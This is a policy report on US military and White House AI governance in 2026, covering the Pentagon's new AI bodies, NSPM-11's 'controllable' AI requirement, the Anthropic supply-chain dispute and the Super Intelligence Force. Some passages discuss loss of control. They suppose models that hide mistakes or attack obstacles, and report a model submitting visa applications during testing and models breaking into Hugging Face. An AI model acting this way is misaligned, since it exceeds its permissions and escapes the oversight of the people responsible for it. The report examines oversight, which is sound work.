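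On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia. Peniston (2026) reports in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* that it will be the twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up its own component of the command.

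Autonomous weapons and frontier AI are different subjects, since a simple drone can be autonomous without frontier AI, and frontier AI has uses other than weapons, such as chatbots. The command is still good evidence of priorities, because a combatant command has a commander, a staff and a claim on the budget. It might improve safety by bringing together people who have seen autonomous systems fail, but its success will presumably depend on getting such systems into use.

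### The committee on artificial general intelligence

Congress gave the Pentagon a committee to consider more advanced AI. Senator Mike Rounds proposed it in a July 2025 bill as the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" (U.S. Senate, 2025). House and Senate negotiators then put a version into the annual defence act, as DefenseScoop reported in *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). When the act became law on 18 December, the committee was called the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee.

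Its members are senior enough to change policy. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and the second-ranking officers of the armed services belong to it. Congress set out their duties in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025):

- to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including artificial general intelligence, and for reducing its risks
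- to forecast which technologies could lead to such AI
- to assess how adversaries might develop and use it
- to study how it would affect the Pentagon's networks and future commanders
- to plan its adoption, with guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision making" and prevent misuse
- to find ways of defending against adversaries who have it

The adoption plan must also assess whether people could override an AI system by technical or other means. This is the closest the committee's mandate comes to addressing loss of control, and it is a better starting point than most of the texts ministers have signed at forums. But Congress did not ask about systems that hide what they are doing, which measure J of the 2023 declaration also omits.

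Hegseth had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) report in *The NDAA* that by 30 June nothing public showed that he had done so or that it had met, though the Pentagon had no duty to announce it. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and needs to meet only once a quarter, so it might meet just three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold worry that busy members will send deputies, who will write something that satisfies Congress but leaves out the difficult disagreements.

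Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth in March for a briefing about the committee. Basumallik and colleagues welcome the request as a sign of interest from Congress. The topics Banks suggested were about competition with China.

The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the report, so outsiders can see how much of it deals with human override and how much with adversaries. The committee then has until the end of 2027 to put its findings into practice.

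### What the government tests for

Another part of the defence act requires a Pentagon team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. The team has until June 2027 to finish the method and until January 2028 to apply it to the major systems. Hegseth's strategy allows 30 days to put a new model into service, so the Pentagon could adopt and replace several generations of models before the first assessment. Only systems with at least 500 users a year count as major. Basumallik and colleagues note that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users, for example in secret work, and could escape assessment.

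In the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump ordered agencies on 2 June to develop a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and Trump ruled out using it as a basis for licensing.

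These tests are relevant to loss of control, because a model that can break into computers could also get around its own restrictions. But a cyber benchmark measures what a model can do, not what it tends to do. A model that attacks only when told to would get the same score as one that also attacks when it finds an obstacle in its way.

Three days later Trump signed a broader directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It contains the best evidence that American security officials have thought about misalignment. It requires all AI that the military and intelligence agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Steerability means being able to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability means being able to monitor and correct it. These two requirements come close to what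 safety researchers want from an aligned model under human control, at least from the point of view of whoever sets the objectives.

Trump also told agencies to prioritise research on both properties, if Congress provides the money, and to write standard testing methods within 120 days. He gave them the same 120 days to change their purchasing rules so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models, which means an agency that moved fast could have the models before it had a way to test them.

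### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It had relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these details, and the dates that follow, from an appeals court's opinion.

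On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on the 26th. Trump told federal agencies to cut ties with the company and accused it of trying to "strong-arm" the government.

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The label had previously been reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Chatham House's *AI and National Security* (2026).

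The Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | Federal court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| First ruling | 26 March: Judge Rita Lin sides with Anthropic for the time being | 8 April: three judges refuse to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Lin finds one designation unlawful | 25 September: the judges uphold the other by two votes to one |
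| Central reason | The government violated Anthropic's constitutional rights | The Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk |

MeriTalk reported that after the first two rulings, Anthropic could not get Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies. Defence contractors could use Claude, but not in their work for the Pentagon.

Lin's August ruling did not change the Pentagon's position. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. In September, the appeals court upheld the designation but delayed the ruling's effect. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk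 designation of Anthropic* (2026).

### The arguments on each side

The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court in May that the main issue was trust. She saw a "very real prospect of new red lines" and said the Pentagon had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). On this view, a commander cannot build a plan around software whose maker might object to it. The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the two purposes, so it was defending the principle that elected governments and the law, not suppliers, should set the limits on military force.

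That principle is reasonable, and many people who dislike this administration would accept it if the supplier were an arms maker. But existing law was not written with AI in mind. A government might lawfully buy personal data on millions of people, more than any human staff could read, and could then use a model to read all of it.

Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that if the Pentagon did not trust Claude, it could stop buying it, and that Congress requires agencies to consider such milder measures first. Dunbar said that labelling the company a threat to national security went further, because it damaged Anthropic's reputation and could drive away other customers.

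Lin agreed that the government had gone too far. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as writing that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

The appeals judges gave more weight to the war. In April they accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they considered its interests mainly financial. They balanced those interests against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had joined the April order, dissented from the final ruling.

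The technology industry is worried about the precedent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the decision troubling and argues that it widens what can count as a supply chain risk. CCIA represents technology companies, which have an interest in setting terms for their customers. Still, a company that watched this dispute might hesitate to tell the Pentagon that a model was unsuitable for some task.

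### A dispute about who controls Claude

Anthropic's limit on surveillance was meant to stop a government from misusing an obedient model, and its limit on autonomous weapons was a demand for human control of force. Neither was about whether Claude does what people tell it. Lin doubted that the Pentagon really feared Anthropic was "a saboteur who would poison its software", but even that danger would come from the company, with the model only as its tool.

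The June directive made the Pentagon's position in the dispute general policy. Trump told agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. This rule appears in the same paragraph as the demand for "controllable" AI, although the two can conflict.

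If a developer discovered that a model already in military use had learned to hide its mistakes, the safest response might be to withdraw or retrain it the same day. But the developer would now need official approval, perhaps from a headquarters in the middle of a battle. The government also has a fair point, since a sudden shutdown could leave soldiers without information they rely on. The two sides could agree in advance on who decides in such an emergency and how quickly, though their court case makes agreement harder.

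Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons might also have helped against misalignment, because it would have kept a person involved who could notice a model behaving strangely. But if Claude had aims that nobody intended, it would matter much less whether Anthropic or the Pentagon had the right to give it orders.

In April Chatham House, a think tank in London, took up the dispute in a panel on "who controls AI, and on whose terms". The organisers asked what happens when companies have more leverage than states, and who is accountable when military decisions rely on private systems. None of their published questions was about whether either companies or states could control the systems.

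### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred term for the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Michael from the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists J.D. Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members.

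Trump described the purpose of his Super Intelligence Force mainly as competition. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force would coordinate federal work so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and would also protect Americans' interests. It answers to the president and his chief of staff. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, points out that it has no statutory authority, so it cannot fine a company or stop a release on its own.

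The task force's first meeting dealt more with safety than its announcement had. On 15 October the members adopted a charter that gives them 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. They also asked the president's science advisers to report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The first two are familiar from discussions of misuse. After the Anthropic dispute, "control" could mean control of models by the state, their makers or people in general, and the advisers' choice of meaning won't be clear until they report.

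The task force's first case suggests that at least some members are thinking about risks from the models themselves. An Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, and *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes this as rogue behaviour. The task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Michael will build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The members discussed no new laws or rules.

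A reporting system could be the most useful thing the American government has done about loss of control, because companies hold nearly all the evidence. However, the official who will run it publicly insisted that Anthropic was a security risk, and a company deciding whether to report an embarrassing incident may wonder whether he will use the report as grounds for another designation. Aviation regulators have long protected pilots who report their own mistakes, and the task force could offer companies similar protection.

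Clayton will also help run a working group on the voluntary accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September. He may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such a body would have the technical knowledge that officials lack, but its members would be writing rules for themselves.

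### Disagreement in Washington and the British comparison

Most of the public resistance to the Pentagon's approach has come from Congress. In the defence act, Congress told the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing security risks when it sets requirements for contractors. Basumallik and colleagues contrast this with Hegseth's strategy, which seemed to put speed above everything else. Congress also required the Pentagon to report within 30 days whenever it waives its policy on autonomous weapons. Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted to investigate whether the administration was moving too fast without adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

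Even these legislators often see people as the source of danger. Lawfare reports that the same act has the National Security Agency write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by other states. Interest in the models' own behaviour grew after the incidents of summer 2026. By September Senator Josh Hawley was pressing OpenAI about the models that had broken into Hugging Face, and another headline that Hendrix read out described Congress as "suddenly waking up to the AI doomsday threat".

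Hegseth has told defence officials to behave as if they were at war, and serving officials rarely disagree with him in public. Annett and Giordano, at the Pentagon's National Defense University, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that the rapid adoption of commercial models changes who has the authority to make decisions. They examine adoption more searchingly than Hegseth did in his strategy, but they hardly protest against it.

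Britain's AI Security Institute has gone further than any of the American bodies in testing whether models take unsanctioned actions, and it has published those it found in its own cyber tests. The benchmark that the US government ordered covers what models can do when asked, and its results are classified. An American officer who wants to know how often a model ignores its limits may therefore learn more from the British institute.

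The comparison is weaker evidence about the two countries' armed forces, because the institute belongs to Britain's technology ministry. Its work does not show that British generals worry more about loss of control than American generals do.
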